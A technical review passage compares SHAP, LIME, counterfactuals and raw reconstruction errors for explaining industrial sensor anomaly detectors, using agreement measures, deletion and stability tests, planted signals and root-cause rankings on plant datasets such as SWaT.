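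However, if the model is linear and SHAP uses one fixed replacement state, sorting the inputs by absolute attribution gives the same order for the prediction and its squared error. Each input's SHAP value for the squared error is its SHAP value for the prediction times a shared factor, which is the deviation with every input replaced plus the actual deviation. LIME's slopes also share a factor, which is twice the actual deviation. The order can change if the model is nonlinear or SHAP uses a varied background.

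Likelihood compensation has the same limitation for a single observation. In a linear model, the corrections differ in size only because the inputs' slopes differ in size. It therefore ranks the inputs in the same order as the sizes of LIME's slopes, except that the penalty may set the smaller corrections to zero and leave them tied. The deviation determines the direction and overall size of the corrections.

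The objection is much weaker for a detector that scores a whole window, because the score depends on the observed readings. When both flow meters read 3, SHAP gives each a value of 0, but when meter 2 sticks at 1, it gives meter 1 a value of 6 and meter 2 a value of −2. Idé and colleagues limit their problem to regression and exclude unsupervised detection. Their objection still applies to explaining a forecast for one sensor, as Fung and colleagues did with SHAP and LIME in their industrial tests.

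Likelihood compensation can correct only the inputs, so its answer depends on which meter someone chose as the target. If meter 1 is used to predict meter 2, the method lowers the healthy meter 1 by 2, but if meter 2 is used to predict meter 1, it raises the stuck meter 2 by 2. Idé and Abe allow for ordinary noise in $y$, but they say that no method can attribute an anomaly properly when $y$ is far outside the expected range. This is a serious restriction in a plant where any sensor can fail.

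Likelihood compensation did well in an office building in India, where the model predicted hourly electricity use from 12 weather and calendar inputs. Consumption was unusual around 19 October. Likelihood compensation highlighted the time of day and the inputs for Saturday and Sunday, which suggested that a Thursday had looked like a weekend. That Thursday was a national holiday, and the model had no holiday calendar. LIME, applied to the deviation, showed much the same weekly pattern throughout the month. This is only one case, and people confirmed the explanation afterwards, but a building manager could use such an answer because it indicates that nothing needs repair.

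### Measuring agreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. All but one said that the raw values from different methods were not comparable. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

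The researchers turned these habits into measures. The "top $k$" are the $k$ features with the largest absolute values. The last two columns show the measures for the flow meters, with $k=2$.

| Measure | Definition | SHAP and additive test | SHAP and subtractive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-$k$ overlap | Number of features in both top-$k$ lists, divided by $k$ | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Number in both lists at the same position, divided by $k$ | 1 | 0 |
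| Sign agreement | Number in both lists with the same sign, divided by $k$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient for a chosen set of features | 1 | −1 |

For $n$ features without ties, Spearman's coefficient is $1-6\sum d_i^2/(n^3-n)$, where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s positions in the two rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Krishna and colleagues also define a stricter measure that requires the same position and sign, and another that counts how many pairs of features appear in the same order.

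The overlap is 1 in both columns because there are only two meters to choose from, so this measure alone can hide a complete reversal. Some published figures have a similar problem. In one experiment on criminal-risk data, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features, where two random lists would overlap by 0.71 on average. For the top five of SWaT's 51 sensors, the average would be only about 0.10.

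Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on tables, text and images. For a recurrent network that classified news, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both treated whole regions as single inputs. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement grows with the number of features and the complexity of the model. If so, the methods should disagree more when a window is split into thousands of separate readings than when each sensor is treated as one input.

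To see how people resolve disagreements, the study also showed 25 participants from universities and companies pairs of explanations for the same prediction. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and one of the gradient methods in only 7%. In a third of the cases, they chose a method because they believed it was generally better, for example because of its theory or because its paper was newer. In another third, they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky in a control room, because an operator who keeps only the explanations that confirm a suspicion cannot learn from them that the suspicion is wrong.

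Fourteen participants said they encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two proposed using a metric such as fidelity. Metrics may not resolve it, because they also conflict with one another, according to *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*.

Agreement between two methods should also be compared with how consistent each method's own results are. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), two LIME runs on unchanged data had a median rank correlation of 0.944. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* ran Kernel SHAP five times per case. The leading feature stayed first about 96% of the time on two data sets, but only 70% on a third, or 80% with a more carefully chosen background. Retraining the model can change the rankings more than rerunning the method does. *Differentiable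 Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) retrained an anomaly detector from different random starts, and Kernel SHAP's overall feature rankings had a correlation of only 0.67 between versions. A correlation of 0.7 between SHAP and LIME would mean little if SHAP's own rankings were no more consistent than that.

No study seems to have applied these measures to SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals on a time-series anomaly detector. The closest figures come from Idé and Abe, who compared likelihood compensation with LIME and Shapley values on the five largest outliers in each of three tabular datasets.

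| Data set | Method | Top-quarter overlap | Rank correlation | Matching signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | LIME | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| | Shapley values | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| California house prices | LIME | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| | Shapley values | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Diabetes | LIME | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| | Shapley values | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

In the California row for LIME, the two methods ordered the inputs almost identically but agreed on fewer than half the signs. This would be expected if the model is nearly linear around each outlier, because the correction then has the opposite sign to the slope whenever the observation is below the prediction. The table doesn't compare LIME with Shapley values directly, and it covers only five outliers per data set.

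### Two comparisons on sensor data

Studies of multivariate time series have mostly compared explanations side by side. In 2020, Ates and colleagues compared their counterfactual method, CoMTE, with LIME and Kernel SHAP on supercomputer monitoring data. The model was a random forest that classified faults by type using 11 statistics per metric, such as the mean and percentiles.

To explain one memory leak, CoMTE replaced two metrics. SHAP gave non-zero values to 187 statistics. LIME showed ten statistics, its default number, and its top two came from the two metrics CoMTE had replaced. This is anecdotal evidence that a surrogate model and a counterfactual can agree.

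The contrast between 2 and 187 exaggerates the difference, because the 2 are metrics and the 187 are statistics. With 11 statistics per metric, the 187 could come from as few as 17 metrics. The methods also differed in what they explained. CoMTE searched for changes that would make the run look healthy, while SHAP's values also reflected what set a memory leak apart from the other faults.

Ates and colleagues tested the methods on simple classifiers whose metrics were known, with the same number of metrics in each method's explanations. SHAP's and CoMTE's explanations included only metrics that the classifier used, while LIME's sometimes included unused ones on two of the four data sets. CoMTE's explanations also changed least between similar samples. These results don't cover anomaly detectors trained on normal data. The researchers had an autoencoder, but they didn't apply LIME or SHAP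 to it because it took the time series directly as input. Later methods removed that obstacle by grouping readings by sensor.

*ASTRO* (Yar, Lail and Shah, 2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. It applies four methods to one SWaT detector: SHAP, LIME, a counterfactual method and Grad-CAM, which highlights the time steps that most influenced a network's output. The detector combines a graph of the plant's devices with a recurrent network. It was trained on labelled attacks, so it is a classifier, and it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of 0.990.

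The paper shows one plot per method. It describes SHAP as highlighting the attacked level sensors and the pumps connected to them. LIME's rule is that a flow rate passed a limit while a valve stayed open. The paper's examples of counterfactual changes are lowering a pressure or closing an actuator. The three explanations could be compatible descriptions of one disturbance, or three different diagnoses.

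*ASTRO* illustrates the methods but reports no overlap or rank correlation to measure their agreement, and it doesn't state which background data SHAP used. Yar and colleagues say the SHAP plot confirms that the network located the attack correctly, but a single chosen window cannot show how often it does so.

### Agreement with shared replacement values

On the flow meters, SHAP, on/off LIME and both replacement tests all calculate their values from the same four detector scores, and those scores depend on the replacement values. If all four methods identify the same sensor, their agreement is therefore not independent evidence, though an operator might treat it that way. Here are the results for two normal replacement states.

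| Both meters in the replacement state | Additive | Subtractive | SHAP | On/off LIME | Meter blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | Meter 1 (healthy) |
| 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | Meter 2 (stuck) |

The methods agree on every number in each row, but in the first row they are all wrong. The stuck meter already reads 1, so replacing it changes nothing, and only the healthy meter differs from the replacement state. When only one sensor changes, there is no interaction to divide, so the methods agree. They would also agree in a large plant whenever the background matched the readings of the faulty sensor and all but one of the healthy ones.

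Some agreement between the methods also follows from their mathematics. Idé and Abe show that when the model's third-order and higher effects are negligible, Shapley values match a version of integrated gradients, which adds up the detector's slopes along a path from a replacement state to the real input. LIME with very small noise gives the slope at the end of that path.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a training method that lets developers control how much explanation methods disagree. A detector trained this way could produce more consistent explanations that give no new information about which sensor is broken.

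The extra detector runs are better used to repeat one method with different replacement values. For the flow meters, changing the replacement value from a normal flow of 1 to a normal flow of 3 reverses SHAP's ranking, so the operator should not send a technician to either meter based on SHAP alone.

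## How can an explanation be tested when the true cause is unknown?

Agreement between methods is weak evidence that any of them is right, so researchers also test explanations against the detector. These tests suit the many real alarms whose cause nobody has confirmed. They measure an explanation's faithfulness to the detector but cannot show whether it identifies the broken sensor. Testing a counterfactual's validity takes only one run of the detector, to check whether the altered window passes as normal. SHAP and LIME return lists of numbers, which researchers must turn into changes to the window before testing them.

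### Deleting the top-ranked readings

The usual way to do this is a deletion test:

1. Rank the inputs by their attributions.
2. Give the top-ranked input its replacement value, run the detector and record the anomaly score.
3. Replace the next input as well, and continue down the list until nothing is left.
4. Plot the score against the share of inputs replaced, and calculate the area under the curve.
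5. Do the same for random orders and compare the areas.

If the explanation is faithful, the score should fall early, which makes the area small.

For the two flow meters, the readings are (3, 1) and the score is 4. SHAP with replacement values of 0 ranks meter 1 first. Replacing meter 1 lowers the score to 1, and replacing meter 2 as well lowers it to 0, so the area under the score curve is 1.5 on an axis from 0 to 1. In the opposite order, the score rises to 9 before it falls to 0, and the area is 5.5. The average for a random order is 3.5, so SHAP passes the test with an area of 1.5, even though meter 1 is healthy.

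SHAP and LIME also pass the deletion test on real data. For each of six models, *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) deleted the five features that each method ranked highest. The predicted probabilities changed by an average of 18.3 percentage points for SHAP and 16.3 for LIME, compared with 4.7 for random features. The data were tables of separate records, though, not windows of sensor readings.

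### The test needs replacement values too

A deletion test must replace the deleted readings with other values, just as SHAP does. If the test and an explanation method use the same replacement values, the test will tend to favour that method. The table shows how strong this effect can be for the flow meters. Each cell gives the area under the curve, so lower is better.

| Order of deletion | Test replaces readings with 0 | Test replaces readings with 3 |
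|---|---|---|
| SHAP with replacement values of 0 (meter 1 first) | 1.5 | 3 |
| SHAP with replacement values of 3 (meter 2 first) | 5.5 | 1 |
| Random (average) | 3.5 | 2 |

Each version of SHAP does better than the random order on the test that uses the same replacement values as it does, and worse on the other test. Both replacement states are normal, so the detector provides no basis for choosing between the tests.

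Repeating the test with other replacement values at least shows whether the result depends on them. In the freight study, a second version of the test kept every yes/no feature at exactly 0 or 1, and SHAP and LIME still did about three times as well as random deletion. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) uses three replacement rules on a time-series classifier, overwriting the network's internal description of each deleted stretch with zeros, equal weights for all concepts, or the training average.

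A random order is also not a sufficient control. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, found that an unsuitable replacement can push a series so far from the training data that a classifier's confidence drops from 1 to 0 after one or two steps, whichever readings are replaced. A researcher who tested only the top-ranked readings would mistake this drop for evidence of an excellent explanation. Šimić, Veas and Sabol therefore also replace the lowest-ranked readings first and measure the gap between the two confidence curves, weighting the early steps most. A gap near zero means that the explanation or the replacement rule is useless, and a negative gap means that the ranking is reversed.

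Their experiments covered 12 attribution methods, 23 replacement rules and five network designs. No attribution method or replacement rule was best throughout. To combine the rankings from different rules, they give more weight to a rule if the best explanation method scores well under it. This reduces the influence of destructive replacements but doesn't remove the circularity. In the flow-meter table, the two orders differ by 4 when the test uses 0 and by only 2 when it uses 3. A weighting based on that gap would favour the first test, and therefore the version of SHAP that uses 0.

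### Heartbeats and rolled steel

Two papers at the 2024 International Conference on Computational Science (ICCS) were early attempts to compare SHAP and LIME on anomaly detectors quantitatively rather than visually. *Visual Explanations and Perturbation-Based Fidelity Metrics for Feature-Based Models* (Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa) used ECG5000, a set of 5,000 heartbeats from one patient, each with 140 time steps. An autoencoder trained on normal beats reconstructed each beat, and a small classifier used the reconstruction errors to label it normal or anomalous, with 98% accuracy.

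They added noise to the readings instead of deleting them, using three patterns: in proportion to the attributions, in inverse proportion to them, or only to the top fifth of readings. They scaled the noise to the beat itself, to a typical beat of the same class or to a typical beat of the opposite class, and measured how much accuracy the classifier lost as the noise grew. Combining the patterns and scales gave nine tests for each class of heartbeat, and the best explanation method depended on the test.

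| | SHAP best | LIME best | Raw errors best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous beats (9 tests) | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Normal beats (9 tests) | 3 | 6 | 0 |

Some of these wins are tiny. In one test SHAP beat LIME by 0.4029 to 0.4027, although LIME's results were repeatable only to the second decimal place. Mozolewski and colleagues conclude that SHAP is the most faithful method, partly because it won the tests that separated the methods most clearly, but a biased test can also separate methods clearly. A single-channel electrocardiogram cannot be used to test how well a method ranks sensors.

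The industrial study has many variables but no time windows. In *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process*, Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues simulated a mill that presses steel strip thinner in four stages. They generated 20,000 observations of 42 variables, with 3% of the observations anomalous, and trained eight detectors. The best detector, a plain autoencoder, found 74% of the anomalies, and 76% of its alarms were correct. They explained each detector's alarms with SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals, using two settings for each method, which made 48 combinations.

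Their faithfulness score replaces 20 random variables at a time, 100 times over, and calculates a correlation:

$$\mu_F=\operatorname{corr}_S\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\;f(x)-f(x_S)\Bigr)$$

Here $S$ is the set of replaced variables, $\phi_i$ is the attribution of variable $i$, and $x_S$ is the observation after the replacement. The score is high if replacing sets with a large total attribution causes a large drop in the anomaly score. SHAP did best on all eight detectors, and reducing its background from 100 samples to 20 did not worsen its results. LIME did reasonably well on tree-based detectors but poorly on autoencoders. Counterfactuals came last except on the autoencoders, where they beat LIME.

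This test suits SHAP unusually well. Kernel SHAP fits its values so that their sums predict the detector's score when some inputs are replaced, which is close to what the correlation measures. The match is imperfect because Kernel SHAP's regression gives medium-sized sets of inputs very little weight.

The counterfactuals had the opposite problem. Jakubowski and colleagues turned each one into attributions by subtracting the altered reading from the real one. For the flow meters, the counterfactual (3, 3) repairs the stuck meter, and the attributions are 0 for meter 1 and 1 − 3 = −2 for meter 2. If the test replaces readings with 3, replacing meter 1 changes nothing and replacing meter 2 lowers the score by 4. The correlation between the attributions and the drops in score is −1, so the correct repair gets the worst possible result because it raises a reading. The low scores for counterfactuals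 are therefore weak evidence against them.

The study also measured how widely an explanation spreads across variables, using an entropy that runs from 0 for a single variable to 3.73 for 42 equally weighted ones. Most explanations were near the upper end, so an operator would have to look at nearly every variable in the mill. SHAP's explanations of the autoencoders were much more concentrated for motor failures, which affected only one variable.

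### Replacing noise from a wood planer

In *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026) test explanations for an autoencoder that detects broken, stuck or uneven boards from the sound of an industrial wood planer. They convert each ten-second recording into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how loud each frequency is at each moment. An explanation method marks the suspicious moments, then the test replaces them with the autoencoder's reconstruction and runs the detector again. The faithfulness score is the share of the reconstruction error that disappears, or zero if the error grows.

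They compared raw error maps with five methods based on the network's gradients, including a variant of SHAP. They also trained a second autoencoder to fill in hidden patches of the spectrogram. This masked autoencoder's error map got the highest faithfulness scores.

The design of the test largely explains this result. If the autoencoder reconstructed the altered recording just as it did the original, the overwritten parts would have no error left. Overwriting the parts with the largest errors, which the error map selects, would then reduce the total error fastest. In practice the second reconstruction differs somewhat, so the error map isn't guaranteed the best score, but the test still strongly favors it.

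The flow meters show another weakness of this test. Each meter's reconstruction is the other meter's reading, so overwriting meter 1 gives (1, 1) and overwriting meter 2 gives (3, 3). An explanation that marks only one meter therefore gets a perfect score of 1. Overwriting both meters gives (1, 3), which has the original anomaly score of 4, so an explanation that marks both gets 0, although both readings contribute equally to the mismatch.

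In one version of the test, Elrashid and colleagues overwrite only the seconds marked by the explanation that experts had also marked as anomalous. The result therefore depends on the experts' judgment as well as the detector's behavior. If the detector reacts to a sound that the experts ignored, an explanation that correctly marks the sound gets no credit for it.

They also compared the explanations directly with the experts' marks on 46 recordings. The masked autoencoder's saliency map had the best F-score, a measure that accounts for both missed seconds and false marks. It scored 0.63, although the error map had scored best on faithfulness.

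### Stable explanations can be wrong

A stability test asks whether an explanation changes when it shouldn't. The simplest version repeats the method on the same alarm with another random seed, which for SHAP can also mean a new draw of background data. Another version alters the input slightly. Jakubowski and colleagues made ten altered copies $x'$ of each anomaly and recorded the largest ratio

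$$\mu_S=\max_{x'}\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

which is high if a tiny change in the readings produces a very different list of attributions. SHAP was the most stable on most detectors. LIME was much less stable when it could show only ten of the 42 variables, probably because variables near the cut-off dropped in and out of the list. The counterfactuals were unstable too, which the study attributes to the randomness of the search.

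The third version retrains the model. For each of nine heart diagnoses, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They compared 12 attribution methods, several of them based on SHAP. All the networks were accurate, but for most methods the average correlation between explanations from different networks was only 0.41 to 0.65. SmoothGrad, which averages the network's gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable method, with a correlation of 0.82.

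Arends and colleagues replaced one network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, to find out where the stability came from. An explanation that reflects what the network learned should lose all resemblance to the original once those weights are gone. SmoothGrad's explanations still correlated somewhat with the originals after every layer was random, so part of their stability must have come from the shape of the heartbeat or the design of the network.

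SmoothGrad nevertheless did best in their deletion test. Altering the 30% of readings it ranked highest reduced the network's AUROC to about 0.50, no better than guessing. The AUROC was still 0.92 when the readings Grad-CAM ranked highest were altered instead. A researcher who ran only the deletion test would have missed SmoothGrad's partial independence from the network.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that some instability is unavoidable when inputs are correlated. Suppose two training runs give equally accurate models, one relying mostly on the first of two similar sensors and the other on the second. A ranking of the sensors must then change between the models, misrepresent one of them, or declare a tie. Caraker and colleagues found such instability in 68% of 77 public data sets. They propose averaging the SHAP values of 25 or more models, which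 gives stable results but reports ties between interchangeable inputs. Their results concern a feature's importance across a whole data set, but a plant that retrains its detector could see similar reversals in the explanations of single alarms.

None of these tests can detect a mistake that a method makes every time. Exact SHAP with replacement values of 0 gives the flow meters 6 and −2 on every run. If meter 1 reads 3.1 instead of 3, the values change only to 6.5 and −2.1, so meter 1 still ranks first even though it is healthy. A method that always named meter 1 as the cause, whatever the readings, would be perfectly stable. An unstable explanation can also be correct. If a detector's score depends only on whichever of two sensors has the larger error, a faithful explanation has to switch sensors when the other error becomes larger.

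### Planting a signal

Researchers can also create a known answer by adding a pattern to artificial data, then check whether the explanation identifies the pattern. Kim and Park added such a test to their study of grouped SHAP values because deletion provides no correct answer to compare with. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents a Python package that makes these tests easier to repeat.

The package builds each series by adding a planted signal to a background. The background can be, for example, noise, a random walk or a seasonal pattern. The signal can be a pulse, a peak or a trough, and it differs between the classes the model must tell apart. The package records where each signal lies in each channel. After the user trains a classifier on the data and runs an explanation method, the package compares the attributions with the recorded positions.

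Suppose a series has five time steps, with the signal in steps 2 and 3, and a method gives the steps attributions of 1, 4, 2, 3 and 0. Four of the package's eight measures then give these results:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance mass accuracy | Share of the total attribution that falls on the signal | 0.6 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | Share of the top-ranked steps, as many as the signal has, that fall on it | 0.5 |
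| Pointing game | 1 if the highest attribution falls on the signal, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| AUC-ROC | Chance that a step in the signal outranks one outside it | 0.83 |

The same explanation can look perfect or mediocre depending on the measure. The pointing game suits an operator who will check only one place, while the rank measure is more useful to someone who needs to know the full extent of a fault.

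All these measures assume that the model relies on the planted signal. Baer gives the usual justification, that an accurate model probably uses the signal if nothing else separates the classes. However, generating the data can introduce other differences. For instance, if a program rescales every series to the same overall variation, a strong signal makes the background around it quieter. A network could learn to recognise the quiet background, and an explanation that correctly pointed there would fail the test.

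Šimić and colleagues raise the related objection that a network may need only part of the signal, such as the rising edge of a pulse. An explanation that marks only that part is faithful but seems incomplete. Relevance mass accuracy avoids this problem because all the attribution still falls on the signal.

For anomaly detectors, researchers can check part of the assumption by scoring the same window with and without the planted fault. But even if the fault causes the whole increase in the score, the detector may also rely on readings that aren't faulty. In the flow-meter example, planting a fault in meter 2 raises the score from 0 to 4. The raw error is 4 for each meter, which is correct because the score depends on the mismatch between them. However, the relevance mass accuracy of these errors is only 0.5, because half of the total error falls on the meter with no planted fault.

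### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attributions from methods that are both complete and linear can be useless for predicting how a model behaves, even when calculated exactly (*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024). A method is complete if its values add up to the output minus the average output over the replacement data, which is SHAP's efficiency axiom. It is linear if it explains a sum of separate functions, one for each input, by explaining each function separately. SHAP with marginal replacement and integrated gradients both have these properties.

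The theorem also requires a class of models flexible enough to change their behaviour near the input without changing their output at the input itself or their average output over the replacement data. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

A detector with one sensor is enough to show the idea. The sensor reads 3, and its replacement value is 0.

| Reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
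| Score of detector A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Score of detector B | 0 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Completeness requires the attribution to be 4 − 0 = 4 for both detectors, but a higher reading would raise A's score and lower B's. If an operator sees only the 4 and has to say whether the score would rise, any fixed rule gives the same answer for A and B, so it is right about one and wrong about the other. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a rule that answers "rise" with probability $p$ is right about A with probability $p$ and about B with probability $1-p$. These probabilities add up to 1, as they do for someone who guesses without seeing the attribution. Linearity extends the argument to many sensors, because when the score is a sum of functions of individual sensors, the method treats each function separately.

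The theorem rules out a general guarantee that complete and linear attributions reveal how a model responds near an input, whether it ignores a feature there, or which change would improve the output. It doesn't show that SHAP misleads on every detector, and knowing the form of the score can make the attribution informative. If an operator knows that the toy detector computes $(x_1-x_2)^2$, they can calculate the slope from meter 1's SHAP value of 6 and its reading of 3, as $2\times6/3=4$. Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, because SHAP has both.

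*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, which applies even to very simple functions if some of their inputs are correlated as a group. It proposes avoiding this limit by giving attributions to whole groups of inputs.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to direct what-if queries, because these don't reduce the detector's behaviour to one number per sensor before anyone asks a question. To learn whether a higher reading would raise the score, an operator can run each detector at a reading of 4, which gives a score of 6 for detector A and 2 for detector B. Questions about a whole neighbourhood of readings take more runs, and a random sample can still miss a narrow region where the detector behaves differently. The operator must also know what to ask, and no query to the detector can show which flow meter is stuck.

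## How often do the methods name the sensor that was at fault?

Researchers measure root-cause accuracy on faults that they introduced themselves or that experts have diagnosed. They run an explanation method on the anomaly, rank the sensors by attribution and note the position of the faulty one.

### Scoring a ranking

Top-$k$ recall is the share of a fault's sensors that appear among the first $k$ in the ranking, averaged over all faults. If an attack hits two sensors and only one of them is in the top three, its top-3 recall is 0.5. A random ranking of $n$ sensors has an expected recall of $k/n$. For SWaT's 51 sensors, this is 5.9% for $k=3$, 9.8% for $k=5$ and 19.6% for $k=10$.

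Fung and colleagues introduced AvgRank, which divides the faulty sensor's position in a method's ranking by the number of sensors and averages the result over the faults. With 51 sensors, a perfect method gets 0.02 and a random order averages 0.51. A method that ranks the faulty sensor first in half the cases and 20th in the rest has an AvgRank of 0.21, and so does one that alternates between 10th and 11th place. But an operator who checks the top three sensors would find the fault half the time with the first method and never with the second.

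Confidence-weighted recall also counts how strongly a method points to the faulty sensor. Mishra and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{CW}@k=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j\in F\cap R_k}\frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_{\ell}|\phi_\ell|}$$

where $F$ is the set of faulty sensors, $R_k$ is the top $k$ in the ranking and $\phi_j$ is the attribution of sensor $j$. A faulty sensor in the top $k$ earns its share of the total attribution, and one outside the top $k$ earns nothing. If a method handed out its attributions at random, the expected score would be the top $k$ sensors' share of the total divided by the number of sensors, which is at most 0.02 for SWaT.

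The three flow meters from the earlier example, with meter 2 stuck, show how the measures work on a single alarm.

| Method | Attributions | Position of meter 2 | Top-1 recall | Position / number of meters | CW@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 1, 4, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| SHAP, mean of 0 | 6, −4, 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SHAP, conditional | 1.67, 4.67, 1.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

### Raw errors at the moment of the alarm

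Early results for raw-error ranking looked good. Fung and colleagues cite a study that evaluated only ten of the 32 SWaT attacks, and in eight of those the few largest errors led to the attacked part. Another study tested only two attacks.

They therefore assembled a much larger test, with 32 attacks on SWaT and 15 on WADI. Some attacks changed several parts of the plant at once, and counting each changed part separately gives 43 manipulations on SWaT and 24 on WADI. Adding 89 simulated cases from the Tennessee Eastman process brings the total to 156.

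Besides the three deep forecasters (the CNN, GRU and LSTM), the study used two statistical detectors that process each sensor separately. An autoregressive model predicts a sensor's next reading from its last ten. PASAD measures how far a sensor's recent signal has moved from a compressed description of its normal signal. For each detected manipulation, the study ranked the sensors by their scores when it was first detected.

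| Detector | Detected | Ranked first | In top 5 | In top 10 | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |
| Guessing (approximate) | | 2% | 9% | 18% | 0.5 |

Ranking sensors by the deep detectors' errors finds the manipulated one far more reliably than guessing, but an operator who checked the ten sensors with the largest errors would still miss it in about three cases out of ten. The statistical detectors did worse, probably because they ignore the relations between sensors. When a pump responds correctly to a false level reading, a detector that analyses the pump alone can flag the pump as unusual but cannot connect this to the level reading.

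The rows cover different manipulations because each detector missed different ones. The GRU has the best AvgRank but detected the fewest manipulations, so some of its lead may come from easier cases. The CNN ranked the right part first more often than the GRU, despite its worse AvgRank.

### A clean test that did not carry over

Fung and colleagues then compared raw errors with eight attribution methods: replacement tests (additive and subtractive), LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and four methods based on the network's gradients. The simplest gradient method, the saliency map, multiplies each reading by the slope of the total error at that reading. The two flow meters have readings of 3 and 1 and slopes of 4 and −4, so they score 12 and −4, and the healthy meter ranks first. The other three gradient methods are SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients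 that draws its starting points at random from the training data.

They built an artificial test to choose the most promising methods. They took a normal window, ran the network on it and treated its forecast as the true next state, so the error was zero. They then changed one sensor in the window by two standard deviations and ran the network again. Only that change could have caused the new error, so a correct method should rank the changed sensor first.

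Saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA did best. For the CNN on SWaT, the changed sensor's average rank was 2.6 with saliency maps and with SHAP, 3.8 with LEMNA and 16.4 with raw errors. SHAP beat raw errors on all but the Tennessee Eastman data. The test puts raw errors at a disadvantage by design, because the researchers changed the network's input but not the next state, which is compared with the network's output to calculate raw errors.

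LIME and the replacement tests were generally weaker, and Fung and colleagues left them out of the main comparison on attacks. They suggest that LIME's linear model cannot capture the interactions between sensors, but that can't be the whole reason, since Kernel SHAP also fits a linear model. The replacement tests may have been weaker because the researchers replaced each sensor's readings with that sensor's mean. If they had used the readings from before the change, the subtractive test would have ranked the changed sensor first every time, because replacing any other sensor would have had no effect.

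The order reversed on the attacks and simulated faults. This table gives the AvgRank at the moment of detection.

| Detector | Raw errors | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.187 | 0.257 | 0.224 | 0.246 |
| GRU | 0.141 | 0.221 | 0.193 | 0.242 |
| LSTM | 0.171 | 0.248 | 0.214 | 0.236 |

All three attribution methods did better than guessing, but none did as well as the raw errors, which take no extra computation. SHAP and LEMNA explained only the forecast for the sensor with the largest error, so they might have done better if they had explained the total error. The saliency maps did explain the total error, though, so that restriction can't be why they did worse than the raw errors.

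### Too early or too late

The delay between the start of a manipulation and the alarm made a large difference to how well the methods identified the sensor at fault. If a forecaster with a 50-step history raises the alarm at once, its input window is full of normal readings, and an attribution method has nothing abnormal to find. If the alarm comes minutes later, the window may show mostly the plant's reaction to the manipulation. Fung and colleagues divided the detected cases by delay. These are the AvgRanks for the CNN.

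| Steps from start to alarm | Cases | Raw errors | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 52 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| 50–99 | 10 | 0.228 | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
| 100 or more | 41 | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.096 |

Half the alarms came within the first 50 steps, and every method did badly on these, with LEMNA close to random guessing. SHAP was most accurate for delays of 50 to 99 steps, but only ten cases fell into that range. Raw errors were most accurate for the late alarms, which is odd if side effects are the main problem. Different kinds of manipulation causing early and late alarms may explain this.

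A second comparison avoids this problem by keeping the same cases and changing the timing. Fung and colleagues moved the input window so that it began exactly when the manipulation did. LEMNA's AvgRank for the CNN fell from 0.246 to 0.112, and LEMNA became the best method for all three detectors. They conclude that attribution methods outperform raw errors when the window starts with the anomaly. Their results hardly support this for SHAP, which caught up with raw errors but did not clearly pass them. Its AvgRank was 0.167 against 0.164 for raw errors with the CNN, 0.139 against 0.146 with the GRU, and 0.171 against 0.177 with the LSTM.

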